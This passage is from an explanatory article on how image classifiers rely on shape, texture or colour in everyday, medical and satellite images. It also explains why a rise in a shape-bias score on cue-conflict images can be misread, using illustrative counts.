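remaining performance = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

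If guessing gives 10%, a network scores 90% on the originals and greyscale lowers this to 50%, half of its performance remains.

| Images | Largest losses | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Shape, especially local shape | Removing texture or colour did little |
| Medical images | Colour, in most data sets | Chest X-rays have no colour to remove; blood cells and tissue also lost some accuracy without texture |
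| Satellite and aerial images | Texture | Colour mattered too, and local shape mattered less than in everyday photographs |

The networks for everyday images started from ImageNet weights and the others from scratch. This is unlikely to explain the differences between domains, because the everyday networks relied on local shape even more when they also started from scratch. The differences make sense given the classes, since farm fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns from above, and pathologists read the colours of stained tissue.

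The test shows which cues a trained network uses, but not whether colour is the *intended* feature for medical images. A network uses whatever predicted the label in its training data. In stained tissue, colour carries information about disease, but it also varies with the hospital's stain and scanner. A network that lost half its accuracy in greyscale could be depending on the signs of disease or on the differences between hospitals. Similarly, green might indicate farmland in summer satellite images but fail to identify the same fields in winter.

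Choosing the intended feature requires knowledge of the task, such as a pathologist's account of what distinguishes the classes, and a judgement about what will stay the same where the model is used. The team can then test that judgement on tissue from a hospital that uses a different stain. Training a tissue classifier to prefer shape could remove information it needs. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning to this effect from Lucieri and colleagues' 2022 study of skin lesion classification.

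### What a rise in the score means

Suppose that a new training method raises a network's shape-bias score from 33% to 50% on 1,200 cue-conflict images. These illustrative counts show two ways in which it could happen:

| Answers | Before | More shapes named | Fewer textures named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 300 | 450 | 300 |
| Texture | 600 | 450 | 300 |
| Neither | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Score | 33% | 50% | 50% |

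If shape answers rose to 450, a practitioner may infer that the network now follows shape more often when style transfer puts shape and texture in conflict. If they stayed at 300, the network follows shape no more often than before and has probably become worse at recognising textures, at least in stylised images. Neither result is evidence that the network will cope better with noisy images, scans from a new hospital or photographs of cows on beaches.

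If accuracy on damaged images rose along with the shape-bias score, the practitioner should compare the method with an equally varied form of augmentation unrelated to shape, such as DeepAugment with AugMix. Similar gains from both would suggest that variety was responsible. To choose between finished models, it is better to measure accuracy on images that differ from the training data in the expected way. Where texture or colour is the intended feature, a higher shape-bias score is a reason to check whether the network can still recognise that feature.
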